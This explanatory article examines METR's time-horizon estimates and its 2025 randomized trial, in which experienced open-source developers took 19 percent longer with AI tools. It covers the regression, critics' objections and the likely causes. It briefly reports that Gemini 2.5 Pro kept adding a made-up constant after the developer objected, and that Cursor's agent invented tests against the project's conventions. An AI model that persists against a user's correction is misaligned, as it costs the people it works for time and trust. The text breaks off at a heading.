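METR's estimates also depend on the shape of the curve. The logistic curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks close to 100 percent, but real models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

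A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until March 2026 the fitting procedure penalized steep curves, a common way to avoid fitting noise in the data, but the penalty was too strong and made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing it cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

The correction generally raises 80 percent horizons, so the 15-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably a little low. If the true figure were 20 minutes, β would be about 1.26 and the chance of success on a two-hour task would fall from 33 to 29 percent, which would hardly change the prediction for the trial.

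Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon falls in this 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in its success rate can move the figure by many minutes.

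METR also discards information by reducing every result to a pass or a fail. On a RE-Bench problem, a model that gets most of the way to the human score earns the same zero as one that does nothing. In a survey of possible measures for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham describes an alternative that estimates how long a person would need to reach the model's actual score. This would give more precise results from the same number of runs, but METR would have to know how human scores rise over time on every task, rather than the score at a single point.

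Errors in the human times are harder to fix. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Many tasks probably rank among the longest because their recorded times are too high. This could greatly inflate the horizons of the strongest models, but Barry found little effect on the 50 percent horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

Kwa defends the trend more firmly than any single horizon. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that halving every horizon would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by only about 0.6 years. ErnestScribbler's outside analysis supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, while an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

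Comparing time horizons with METR's trial depends on the horizon of one model at one time, so a reliable trend doesn't help much. If the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, its horizon could be anywhere from 26 minutes to 2 hours 18 minutes, and its chance of success on a two-hour task could be anywhere from 18 to 53 percent.

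## The 2025 trial: design, result and objections

According to the time-horizon curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has about a one-in-three chance of finishing a two-hour task on its own. Experienced developers in METR's trial used the same model or the slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks of about that length.

### The developers and their issues

Becker and colleagues looked for participants among their own contacts, in Reddit groups for Python and machine learning, and among active contributors to popular open-source projects on GitHub. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey, and METR kept about 20 who knew their project well and had time to take part. Several left early. METR also stopped collecting work from three people, two because their projects had paused and one for cheating widely on the first set of issues.

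The 16 developers who remained had, on average, worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 commits. The projects include scikit-learn, GHC (the main compiler for the programming language Haskell) and Transformers, a popular library for running AI models. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

METR asked the developers to list issues of two hours or less and to split up bigger jobs. For each issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. METR flipped its simulated coin only after that, so no one could adjust a forecast to suit the outcome.

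One issue concerned a function in stdlib that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it wrongly returned a separate sentence for every extra exclamation mark. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The issue was randomly assigned to "AI-disallowed", and the fix took 24 minutes, with no further work after review. The one-hour forecast was more than double the actual time, and errors of that size are one reason a trial like this needs many issues.

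Developers could use any AI tool on the AI-allowed issues, and METR bought Cursor Pro subscriptions for the 13 of 16 developers who did not already have one. Cursor includes an agent whose changes the developer accepts or rejects. METR gave each developer basic training in the agent during a 30-minute call. On AI-disallowed issues, developers could use ordinary search engines but not generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker described this condition to McKenzie as "development in 2019".

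Developers mostly recorded their screens while they worked. In the 44 usable recordings of AI-allowed work that METR labeled by hand, the most common model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus. The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed.

### From recorded times to 19 percent

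The simplest method is to divide the average time for AI-allowed issues by the average time for the others, which gives a slowdown of 34 percent. But random assignment had put slightly harder issues in the AI-allowed group. Developers had forecast that those issues would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A gap that size could easily arise by chance, but it distorts the comparison. If AI made no difference, the AI-allowed issues should have taken about 9 percent longer, because 116/106 is 1.09. Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives 1.22, so this rough correction reduces the slowdown to about 22 percent.

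Becker and colleagues made the correction with a regression, which fits a formula to all 246 issues at once:

```
log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε
```

*T* is the time the issue took, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. *AI* is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The last term, ε, is the part of that issue's result that the other terms don't account for. The regression sets α, β and δ to make these errors as small as possible overall.

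To see what β means, take two issues with the same forecast, one in each condition. The α and δ terms are the same for both, so the logarithms of their times differ by β on average. Adding β to a logarithm is the same as multiplying the time by *e* to the power β. The change in completion time is therefore:

```
S = exp(β) − 1
```

A slowdown of 19 percent corresponds to a β of 0.174, since *e* to the power 0.174 is 1.19. The 95 percent confidence interval for β runs from about 0.02 to 0.33, or a slowdown of 2 to 39 percent. If AI made no difference, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 3 times in 100.

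Logarithms suit this kind of data because the issues ranged from minutes to hours. In a plain average, one eight-hour issue counts as much as sixteen half-hour ones, so a few long issues can swing the result. The forecasts are useful as a measure of difficulty. Among AI-disallowed issues, their correlation with the actual times was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The formula uses the forecast of how long each issue would take without AI, even when the developer could use AI, because that forecast reflects the difficulty of the issue rather than the expected effect of AI, and the random assignment can't have influenced it.

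In *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025), the computer scientist Ben Recht objects that this formula assumes AI changes everyone's speed by the same percentage. But because the coin flips were random, β still estimates the average effect on the logarithm of time, even if AI helped on some issues and hurt on others. Converting β to a ratio of average times does need a stronger assumption, that the leftovers vary as much with AI as without it. If AI made completion times more erratic, the 19 percent would still describe a typical issue, but the ratio of average times would be higher.

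Becker and colleagues also tried three other versions of the regression. One left out the forecasts, one used the forecast of the time with AI, and one allowed each developer a different baseline speed. All three showed a slowdown.

### What developers and experts had expected

| Who | Change in completion time | How METR got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | -39% | Forecast from a description of the trial while it was running |
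| 54 machine learning specialists | -38% | The same |
| The developers, before | -24% | Forecast for each issue before the coin flip |
| The developers, after | -20% | One overall estimate once the work was done |
| The recorded times | +19% | Regression on 246 issues |

METR told the experts how the trial worked, which projects were in it and how much the developers had used AI before. It also paid for accuracy, offering each expert up to $50, or up to $100 in about a third of cases, with the payment falling with the square of the error. The experts predicted the ratio of time without AI to time with it, which turned out to be 0.84. An economist who predicted a 39 percent cut in time, a ratio of 1.64, would have been off by 0.8 and earned $18 of the $50.

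The developers' second estimate is more surprising, because they had timed themselves on every issue. But they did each issue only once, so a developer who spent two hours on one with AI never found out how long it would have taken without it.

The developers seem to have had a fair idea of where AI would help most, though they were wrong about whether it helped on average. Becker and colleagues sorted the issues by how much time the developer expected AI to save and found that the slowdown shrank steadily as the expected saving grew. There was no slowdown on issues where developers expected AI to save at least a third of the time.

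METR considers the gap between developers' estimates and the measured effect to be better established than the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, but even a 2 percent slowdown would be far from the 20 percent time saving developers thought AI had given them. METR wrote in an August 2025 note on how it presents research that it had considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup" as the message of its main chart. It decided to lead with the slowdown because that was a real measurement. The result was also awkward for METR's own research on time horizons, and playing it down would have misled people if METR was overrating AI.

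In the interview with McKenzie, Becker declines to say that people are always too optimistic, because of the size of the experiment, and instead calls self-reports "unreliable". That is still a problem for anyone who wants to measure the speed of AI research by asking researchers how much AI helps them.

### Sixteen people and an interval close to zero

Critics called the result fragile within a day of publication. Recht quotes Akhil Rao's remark that the error bar comes very close to zero. A slightly different random assignment could have produced an interval that included no effect.

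The 246 issues also come from only 16 people. If one developer is unusually slow with AI, that affects all of that person's issues, so 15 issues from one developer contain less information than 15 issues from 15 developers. METR calculated its main interval as if the issues were independent, which could make it too narrow. Becker and colleagues therefore recalculated it in several ways that group issues by developer. Most gave similar intervals, but a two-stage bootstrap gave a somewhat wider one. This method repeatedly draws 16 developers at random from the original 16, with repeats, then draws issues at random for each and recalculates the effect. The main interval starts at +2 percent, so it wouldn't have to widen much to include zero.

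METR randomized each issue separately, so a confidence interval that doesn't group issues by developer is reasonable for estimating the effect on these 16 people. Grouping is safer for drawing conclusions about experienced developers in general, but that would also require the 16 to be a random sample, and they were not.

A few developers could change the estimated slowdown considerably. When Becker and colleagues at METR excluded the three developers who had not finished some of their AI-disallowed issues, the estimate rose from 19 to 42 percent. Excluding everyone with an unfinished issue, whether AI was allowed or not, gave an estimate of 21 percent.

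The estimates for single developers are noisier still. Three-quarters of the 16 came out slower with AI, but none of these individual results is very reliable. Ruben Bloom, a participant who works on the code behind the discussion forum LessWrong, asked METR for a personal estimate. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, Bloom reports an interval that ran from a 40 percent cut in time to a 200 percent increase. One of the trial's researchers agreed that this didn't contradict Bloom's memory of being faster, because the effects for single developers are "so, so noisy".

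*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later analysis on LessWrong, estimates what similar trials with different people and projects would find. It assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial. A single trial can't show how much, so the analysis uses the variation found in collections of medical and economic trials. The estimate for METR's own developers hardly changes, but the probability that AI causes a slowdown on average across such trials is only 66 to 79 percent, depending on the assumptions. When the variation is taken from the economic trials, the average effect could be anywhere from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more.

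Those last numbers come mostly from the borrowed figures, since one trial provides very little information about how trials differ. They are a good reason not to apply the 19 percent to programmers everywhere, but they don't weaken the case that these particular developers were slower.

Recht asked METR to publish the raw data so that anyone could run their own checks. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the data and code are public, and an economist has already done a statistical replication.

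### Possible flaws in the experiment

Becker and colleagues list 21 possible contributors to the slowdown (the paper's first version had 20). Ten of them are ways the experiment itself could have produced a false result. METR found evidence against five and could not settle the other five.

The evidence against the first five comes largely from repeating the analysis with different data or methods:

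| Version of the analysis | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
| Plain ratio of average times | +34% |
| Without 25 early issues that METR randomized by another method | +20% |
| Only developers who finished all their assigned issues | +21% |
| Only developers who used similar code editors in both conditions | +24% |
| Issues with screen recordings, using self-reported time | +24% |
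| The same issues, using the length of the recordings | +25% |
| Extreme assumptions about 27 issues that no one had reviewed yet | +14% to +23% |

On the same issues, self-reported times and times taken from the recordings give almost the same result. This addresses the most obvious worry, that developers who misjudged their speed might also have misreported their hours. They were evidently good at reporting how long they had worked, even though they were bad at estimating how long the work would have taken without AI.

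The last row concerns changes that were still waiting for review when the trial ended. METR didn't know how long developers would spend on them after review, so it used the average for each condition, which was 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 without. To test this assumption, it assigned an hour to each unreviewed change in one condition and zero to those in the other, then swapped them. Developers were still slower with AI in both cases.

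If developers had abandoned the hardest AI-disallowed issues, the remaining ones would have been easier, which would have made AI look worse. Developers left 13 issues unfinished despite having promised to complete them, seven of them AI-disallowed and six AI-allowed. They also deliberately gave up on 24, most often because the issue proved too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these and found no sign that developers dropped them because AI was allowed or disallowed. This is the least certain of the five checks, because it relies on developers' explanations and the researchers' reading of them, and because the forecasts in the regression can't correct for difficulty that a developer discovered only after starting.

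Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 AI-disallowed recordings that METR labeled, at least once apparently by accident, and did not use it in about 16 percent of the AI-allowed recordings. Both would make the two conditions more alike, so they would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one doubtful choice in the analysis, but they all reuse the same 246 issues, so they can't rule out that the developers or the random assignment of issues were unusual.

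METR couldn't rule out that the order of work biased the result. Developers chose which issue to do next after they knew which ones allowed AI. If they did the AI-disallowed issues while they were fresh and left the others for the evening, their tiredness would have made AI look slower. None of them reported doing this. Recht makes the broader complaint that practice and fatigue carry over from one issue to the next, so an issue's time depends on more than its own random assignment. Recht also objects to calling the study a randomized controlled trial, since the same people worked in both conditions. But using the same people has a large advantage, because differences in skill between two groups of eight could easily have swamped the effect of AI. Practice and fatigue add noise in this design, but they bias the result only if they fall more heavily on one kind of issue than on the other.

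The pay of $150 an hour gave developers little reason to hurry, with or without AI. If this made every task take 10 percent longer, the ratio between the two average times would stay the same. Hourly pay could contribute to the measured slowdown only if it slowed developers more when they had AI. METR considered bonuses for finished issues and rejected them because developers might have split up issues or lowered their standards to earn more.

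Developers also knew they were in a study of AI, and several told METR that this had led them to use it more than was productive. The paper is inconsistent on whether this overuse mattered. According to a chart caption, developers who experimented with AI or used it as much as possible slowed down more than those who used it normally, but according to the text beside the chart, there was no clear effect. Some overuse seems likely, which would mean the trial exaggerated the slowdown.

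Developers may also have done more work on each issue when they had AI. They wrote 47 percent more code per hour of forecast time on issues where AI was allowed, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.16). Developers who said that AI had made them expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, though they may have misjudged this too.

### Were the developers bad at using the tools?

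The most common objection was that the developers didn't know how to use Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison suspected on his blog that the trial had mostly captured developers still learning to fit AI into their work. *Cursor makes developers less effective*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, noted that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had worked much faster with AI, but cautioned that one person's result proves little.

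Becker and colleagues looked for a learning curve in three ways. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial had about the same slowdown as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed issues from each developer made little difference. When the researchers grouped issues by the developer's hours of Cursor use at that point, they saw no clear trend over the first 50 hours.

The paper's chart shows issues taking about 25 percent less time with AI after 50 hours of Cursor use, but all of that data comes from one developer. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Combining the two brings the estimated effect of AI for the most experienced group to roughly zero, according to a footnote in the paper's second version. This makes the evidence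 that practice reverses the slowdown much weaker than it first looked.

Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, replied to the objection in a comment that Willison republished. Over 90 percent of the developers had reasonable experience prompting language models. Before the result was known, outside reviewers who worried about experience had asked almost only about prompting, because most people thought VS Code users could easily pick up Cursor, a similar editor. Forecasters still predicted large time savings after METR told them that only a quarter of the developers had used Cursor, an early figure that turned out to be too low.

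Rush also raises a problem for any trial of this kind. People who have relied on AI for years may get worse at working without it, and a trial of them would then find a bigger speedup, partly because their times without AI had become longer. It isn't obvious whether they or people who have relied on AI less give the right baseline.

A comment under *On METR's AI Coding RCT* reports that 14 of the 16 developers called themselves average or better Cursor users by the end of the trial, and that METR's staff, who had watched the recordings, also thought they were reasonable users. The self-ratings deserve little weight because the developers had just misjudged their own speed, and the staff had no expert users in the trial to compare the developers with.

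Fifty hours is also little more than a week of full-time work. METR's data make it unlikely that the slowdown came from unfamiliar buttons and menus, or from the first few days with a new tool. But only two people had more than 50 hours of experience, so the trial couldn't show what happens after several hundred.

### The people and tasks that stayed out

The trial did not randomize all of the developers' work. Bloom, one of the participants, didn't submit tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI. Bloom also left out large, open-ended work on new features, because small, well-defined tasks were easier to fit into the study. AI might have saved more time on the omitted work. If so, and if other participants made similar choices, the trial underestimated AI's value to them, although its result could still be right for the issues they submitted.

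METR's instructions had the same effect because they asked for short issues. One developer told the researchers that the tasks were the usual kind but "sampled from the small end". Becker and colleagues think this could make AI look either more or less useful. Models do better on small, clear tasks, but so do experts who know the code, which leaves AI less to contribute.

Developers could also decline to take part. During recruitment, no one said they were refusing because they feared losing access to AI. But one participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. That reluctance later spread and became the main problem in METR's second trial.

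Bloom also cautioned that the models available by July 2025 needed much less guidance than those from February, when Bloom had taken part. Bloom found it plausible that AI had been a hindrance in February but much harder to believe that it still was by July, and thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result as current three months later.

### What the authors do not claim

Becker and colleagues expected people to overgeneralize from the trial, and their paper includes a list of conclusions that it doesn't support:

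- **AI fails to speed up most software developers.** The 16 developers and their projects don't represent most software work.
- **AI fails to help people in other fields.** The trial covered only programming.
- **Future AI won't speed up these same developers.** Models had improved a great deal over the previous five years.
- **Nobody could get a speedup from the 2025 tools in this setting.** Cursor used relatively little computing power per request, and better prompts or training a model on a particular project might have helped.
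- **People with far more AI experience would also be slower.** The trial had too few of them to test this.
- **AI never helped these developers.** By METR's estimates, some of them were faster with it.

"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" also says that its result is consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in code that the developer doesn't know. It attributes much of the slowdown to the developers' long experience with the code and to the size and age of the projects, and many programming jobs involve neither long experience with the code nor a large, old project.

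## Why AI help cost time on code the developers knew

Becker and colleagues considered 21 explanations for the slowdown. Ten are possible flaws in the experiment, and the other eleven concern the developers, their projects or the tools. METR thinks five of those eleven probably contributed.

### How METR sorted the possible causes

| METR's verdict | Causes in the work or the tools | Possible flaws in the experiment |
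|---|---|---|
| Likely (5) | Over-optimism about AI, familiarity with the code, large and complex projects, unreliable output, unwritten knowledge | None |
| Unclear (10) | Choosing ease over speed, poor first versions of pull requests, unskilled use of the tools, waiting for output, too little computing per request | Five |
| Unlikely (6) | Outdated models | Five |

The first version of the paper listed nine unclear causes, and the second added the possibility that heavy AI users had declined to take part.

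METR could dismiss outdated models as an explanation for the slowdown because the developers mostly used the best ones available. In the AI-allowed recordings that METR labeled, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 59 percent of issues and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23 percent. METR's conclusions about other possible explanations rest on weaker evidence from interviews, surveys, developers' notes and comparisons between groups of issues.

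For the group comparisons, METR added two terms to its regression:

```
log T = α + β₁ × AI + β₂ × X + β₃ × (AI × X) + δ × log F + ε
```

*X* is 1 for issues in the group of interest, such as the kinds of issue the developer knew well, and 0 for the rest. The effect of AI on the logarithm of time is β₁ outside the group and β₁ + β₃ inside it, so β₃ is the difference between the two effects.

The trial was too small to estimate β₃ well. Even with all 246 issues, the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent. METR collected familiarity ratings for only the later half of the issues, and splitting those in two leaves about 60 in each group. With a quarter of the data, the interval is about twice as wide on the logarithmic scale. If a group of 60 issues showed a 19 percent slowdown, its interval would run from roughly 13 percent less time with AI to 62 percent more.

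The analysis also makes many comparisons. Even if AI had the same effect on every kind of issue, about one comparison in 20 would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Becker and colleagues call their analysis speculative and warn against relying on any one piece of it.

Results from single issues can mislead. Domenic Denicola, a participant who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript version of much of a web browser, gives several examples in an essay on domenic.me. With AI allowed, speeding up some slow tests took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of the estimated 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of an hour. Denicola wondered whether METR had just been unlucky with the coin flips that decided which issues allowed AI. But the estimates were also wrong in both directions on issues without AI, where a bug fix took 6 minutes instead of 20 and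 an infrastructure task took 90 minutes instead of 60. Denicola decided to trust the pooled result over any guess about how particular tasks might have gone.

### Experts working on their own code

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. Before random assignment, they rated their experience with each kind of task from 1 ("never done this") to 5 ("I am an expert") and how much reference material they would need, from extensive documentation to none.

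METR found a larger slowdown on issues developers rated 4 or 5 for experience and on issues they could complete entirely from memory. Developers gave the ratings before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so a bad experience with AI on an issue couldn't have influenced its rating. But METR randomized access to AI, not familiarity, so the familiar issues may have differed in other ways, such as the age or complexity of the code.

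The developers' accounts fit the ratings. One had never written a Git hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point, such as when someone saves a change) and thought it would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a helper function in their own project. The developers found AI much less useful on code they knew well. One wrote that for the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of the code, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."

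An expert often knows the solution before starting. Becker argues in the conference talk that if the remaining work is mostly typing, explaining the task to a model adds a step. Familiarity therefore shortens the time a task takes without AI, but not the wait for a model's output. METR's time-horizon benchmark doesn't capture this effect because it compares models with skilled people who are new to the code.

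This is probably the best supported of the five causes. Two separate ratings and the developers' notes are all consistent with it, and Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which less experienced workers gained more from AI. They still describe the evidence as only moderate because the groups are so small.

### Knowledge that no one had written down

Much of what a maintainer knows about a project is not in its files. One developer in the trial said the team knew what data the code would have to handle, and so knew that one line had to stay for an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model had no access to that data, and the developer found it very hard to put such knowledge into a prompt. Another developer compared AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place.

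On the Latent Space podcast, Becker connects this to how METR designs benchmark tasks. METR wants each task to be fair, meaning that a skilled person with little background could complete it from the information given. Becker thinks this rule excludes a lot of real work, where people rely on a detailed mental picture of the situation that no issue description contains.

Companies have the same problem. *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (Becker, 2025) describes a workshop with software engineers where one attendee recalled that LinkedIn had about 5,000 database tables with "impressions" in their names. An AI system could easily write a query to count page views, but an analyst would first have to know which table to trust.

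The model did not use some of the missing knowledge even though it was available. Denicola had Cursor's agent write many new tests for jsdom, in folders next to existing tests that followed the project's conventions. Each test should link to the issue it covers and reproduce the reported bug exactly. The agent often left out the link, invented other things to test and added too many comments. After Denicola refined the prompt, the agent sometimes wrote three or four good tests in a row, but then it went wrong again and Denicola had to restart the session.

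Models also relied on outdated knowledge. Older kinds of CSS rules, which control how a web page looks, have numbered constants in the browser's code, but newer kinds don't. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant for a newer kind of rule, with a made-up value of 16, even after Denicola objected.

Developers can write some of this knowledge down once, in a file of instructions that the agent reads every time. Denicola didn't do this for jsdom because he thought it would take too long for nine issues spread over a few weekends, though he thought it would be worthwhile for someone who used agents every day. If he was right, developers in the trial lost time to missing instructions on every issue but had little reason to write them.

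### Large, old projects

The third likely cause METR identified is the size and age of the projects. The developers reported that the tools performed worse on large files and large changes. One said that an edit had altered unrelated code, which took time to find and undo, and that AI had "introduced as many errors as it fixed." In another case, the tool couldn't apply its edits to a long file and began changing random parts of it.

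The evidence that project size contributed to the slowdown is weaker than the averages suggest. The average project had 1.1 million lines of code, but stdlib has about 8 million, and the others average a little over half a million. One project had about 60,000 lines, and another was only two years old. METR reported no comparison of the trial's larger and smaller projects. It relied on developers' comments and on a contrast with other experiments in which AI saved time on small new programs, but those experiments also involved different people and tasks.

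At the workshop, Becker described an unpublished test on new projects. METR randomly allowed half the teams at a hackathon to use AI, and several judges scored the results. Becker recalled that the teams with AI scored only about four percentile points higher, but the data were very noisy and the analysis had not been reviewed. The judges also scored what teams built in a fixed time, rather than timing a fixed task. The evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that AI's benefit is large just because a project is new.

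### What the screen recordings show

To see how developers spent their time, METR paid programmers to watch 128 screen recordings, totaling 143 hours, and label what the developer was doing at a resolution of about ten seconds. The labels covered 27 activities, such as reading code, running tests, writing a prompt and cleaning up AI-written code. METR then dropped recordings with cheating, long broken stretches or a length that didn't match the reported time. That left 74 recordings, 44 of them with AI allowed.

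With AI allowed, developers spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent larger shares writing prompts, waiting for output (about 4 percent of their time), and reviewing and cleaning that output (about 9 percent). They were also idle for a somewhat larger share.

Waiting and reviewing took too little time to explain the slowdown by themselves. An issue that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 on average. If 13 percent of that time went to waiting, reviewing and cleaning, they account for about 15 of the 19 extra minutes. AI also saved some time on coding and searching, so the time it added elsewhere must have exceeded 19 minutes. Prompting and idling must account for part of the rest. Developers may also have spent time testing and debugging AI-written code, which could have been labeled as ordinary testing.

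The idle time could be a side effect of waiting. Quentin Anthony, another participant, who leads model training at the AI company Zyphra, discusses this in Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR's findings*. Even waits of 15 to 30 seconds add up, and Anthony blocks social media to avoid getting distracted. One developer in the trial admitted to passing the time on Twitter, while another said they never waited more than about 20 seconds. Because opinions differed so much, METR listed waiting among the unclear causes.

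The percentages may not represent the whole trial. The programmers labeled shorter recordings first, to get through as many as possible, and developers often didn't record small changes they made after a review. The labels also show how developers divided their time, but not which activities caused the delay.

### Output that needed checking and cleaning

Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the changes that Cursor generated. When they rejected a change, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid it. One developer reported wasting at least an hour on an AI solution before discarding it all and writing the code by hand.

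Developers still had work to do after accepting AI-written code. All of them reported having to modify it, and 56 percent said they often made major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line. In the interview with McKenzie, Becker says these developers had strong professional reasons to submit excellent code, because their colleagues would judge them by it. Becker also asks listeners to interpret "style" very broadly when developers say they fixed the style of AI code. It includes whether parts of a program communicate in the right way, which affects how well the project works.

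Developers did most of this cleaning before anyone else saw the code. After review, they spent an average of six minutes more on AI-allowed issues than on the others. That difference could easily be chance, but if it were real, it would make up about a quarter of the slowdown on a two-hour issue. Becker told the workshop that the median pull request needed no further coding after review. METR classed poor first versions as an unclear cause because any flaws in the AI's output mostly took up the author's time rather than the reviewer's.

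Checking still seems to be a major cost with newer tools. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output. These figures come from monitoring teams, without random assignment, so part of the increase could have other causes.

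### A break-even calculation

A simple illustration shows how familiarity and unreliable output work together. Suppose a developer asks AI to do a whole task and throws the result away if it is wrong, then starts again by hand. Let *T* be the time the task takes without AI, *p* the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *c* the time spent on prompting, waiting and reviewing:

```
average time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T
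AI saves time only if c < p × T
```

The developer spends time *c* on prompting, waiting and reviewing in every attempt, but avoids *T*, the time the task takes by hand, only when the attempt succeeds. At a success rate of 40 percent, using AI on a task that takes 60 minutes by hand saves time on average if *c* is less than 24 minutes. For an expert who can do the same task in 30 minutes, the limit is 12 minutes.

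| Time without AI | Break-even cost at 40% success | Break-even if a good result still needs 10 minutes of cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 24 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |

The model is equally good in both rows, but the expert has half as much time to spend on it. Cleaning up its output takes a third of that time, compared with a sixth for the newcomer. The expert may review faster, but typing a description of the task and waiting for the model to respond take about as long for both.

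As an illustration, a 19 percent slowdown turns a 120-minute issue into one of about 143 minutes. If 40 percent of attempts succeeded, redoing the failed ones would take 72 minutes on average, leaving 71 for prompting, waiting and reviewing. In METR's recordings, waiting, reviewing and cleaning took about 19 of the 143 minutes, so prompting and idling would have had to fill the other 52. That seems too much, which suggests that the real process was more complicated.

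If an attempt took 30 minutes in total, the formula would give 143 minutes only at a success rate of about 6 percent. AI may rarely have finished whole issues to the standard the developers wanted. The developers probably also often delegated smaller pieces, kept parts of failed attempts and spent time on testing that wasn't labeled as related to AI.

After a failed attempt, the developer also has to decide whether to try again. If each attempt had an independent 40 percent chance of success, a second try would be as worthwhile as the first. But if the model nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others, a failure suggests the task is a hard one, and the break-even time for the next attempt is much shorter. Anthony recommends stopping after 10 to 15 minutes without progress, which is close to the 12-minute limit in the example.

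### Why developers kept using AI anyway

Developers were free to ignore AI on any issue, so the delays described above explain a slowdown only if they misjudged them. Over-optimism is the remaining likely cause. Both before and after the trial, developers believed AI saved them time, so they had no reason to stop using it.

Anthony describes how the habit forms. Models can often finish documentation, unit tests or routine restructuring in one attempt, and people enjoy getting a tedious job done in ten seconds so much that they start giving AI other work too. Then they reach a task that models handle badly, such as low-level code for graphics chips. After 30 wasted minutes, the developer has to decide whether to spend 30 more hoping the model will succeed or give up and start from scratch. Anthony compares this to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what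 they have already spent on it.

Denicola also enjoyed working with AI, and made a game of getting the agent to do repetitive jobs with as little help as possible. This was more fun than writing similar code over and over, but Denicola doubts it was faster.

Developers may also have knowingly given up speed for ease because they enjoyed the work more. Some told METR that working with AI took less effort, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial. METR considers this explanation unclear, partly because other developers noticed no difference in effort. It also doesn't fit well with the developers' own estimates, since most of them didn't think AI was slowing them down.

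Over-optimism prolonged the other delays because developers kept using AI where an accurate view of its effect would have led them to stop. They knew roughly which issues suited AI, since METR found no slowdown on those where they had expected to save the most time. Using AI only on those issues might have avoided much of the slowdown.

### How reliable AI would have to be

Becker also argues that a model with a good benchmark score might not save time, because developers may need suggestions to be right 95 to 99 percent of the time before they can accept them without much checking. If a model succeeds 50 or even 80 percent of the time, developers have to inspect everything, because they don't know in advance which results are wrong.

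Becker proposed this range without measuring it, but a calculation shows when it would apply. Suppose a thorough review takes 10 minutes and catches every error. If a missed error causes 200 minutes of extra work, skipping the review saves time on average only when fewer than 1 result in 20 is wrong, which means reliability above 95 percent. If a missed error causes 1,000 minutes of extra work, or about two working days, reliability must exceed 99 percent. Errors in a widely used library can easily cause that much work because other people's programs depend on the code.

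The argument is about how often a model must succeed before developers can skip the review. A model can save time at a lower success rate. By the break-even formula, one that succeeds 40 percent of the time still helps if its output is quick to check. A developer can often confirm at a glance that a small script produces the right table. Checking that a change fits a million-line project takes much longer, and most of the trial required that kind of checking.

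### The context lost by delegating part of a job

Becker also argues that delegating part of a job to AI may not save time when the parts are connected. Suppose a model can do part A quickly but can't do part B. If doing B requires knowing how A works, the developer has to study the model's solution before continuing, and may be better off doing both parts.

For example, a job might have two parts, A and B, that each take an expert 40 minutes, for a total of 80. Delegating A to an AI model takes 15 minutes of prompting and checking, which saves 25. But if the developer then needs 30 minutes to understand A well enough to do B, the job takes 85 minutes. A benchmark that tested only A would still record a success, because the model did A correctly.

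Becker believes that this contributes to the gap between benchmarks and the trial, but METR has not measured how much. In line with this, one participant said they "didn't really think about some of the problems" when using AI. A maintainer who hasn't thought through a change could also have more trouble working on that code later, and a trial that times single issues would count only part of the lost time.

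### Less computing per request

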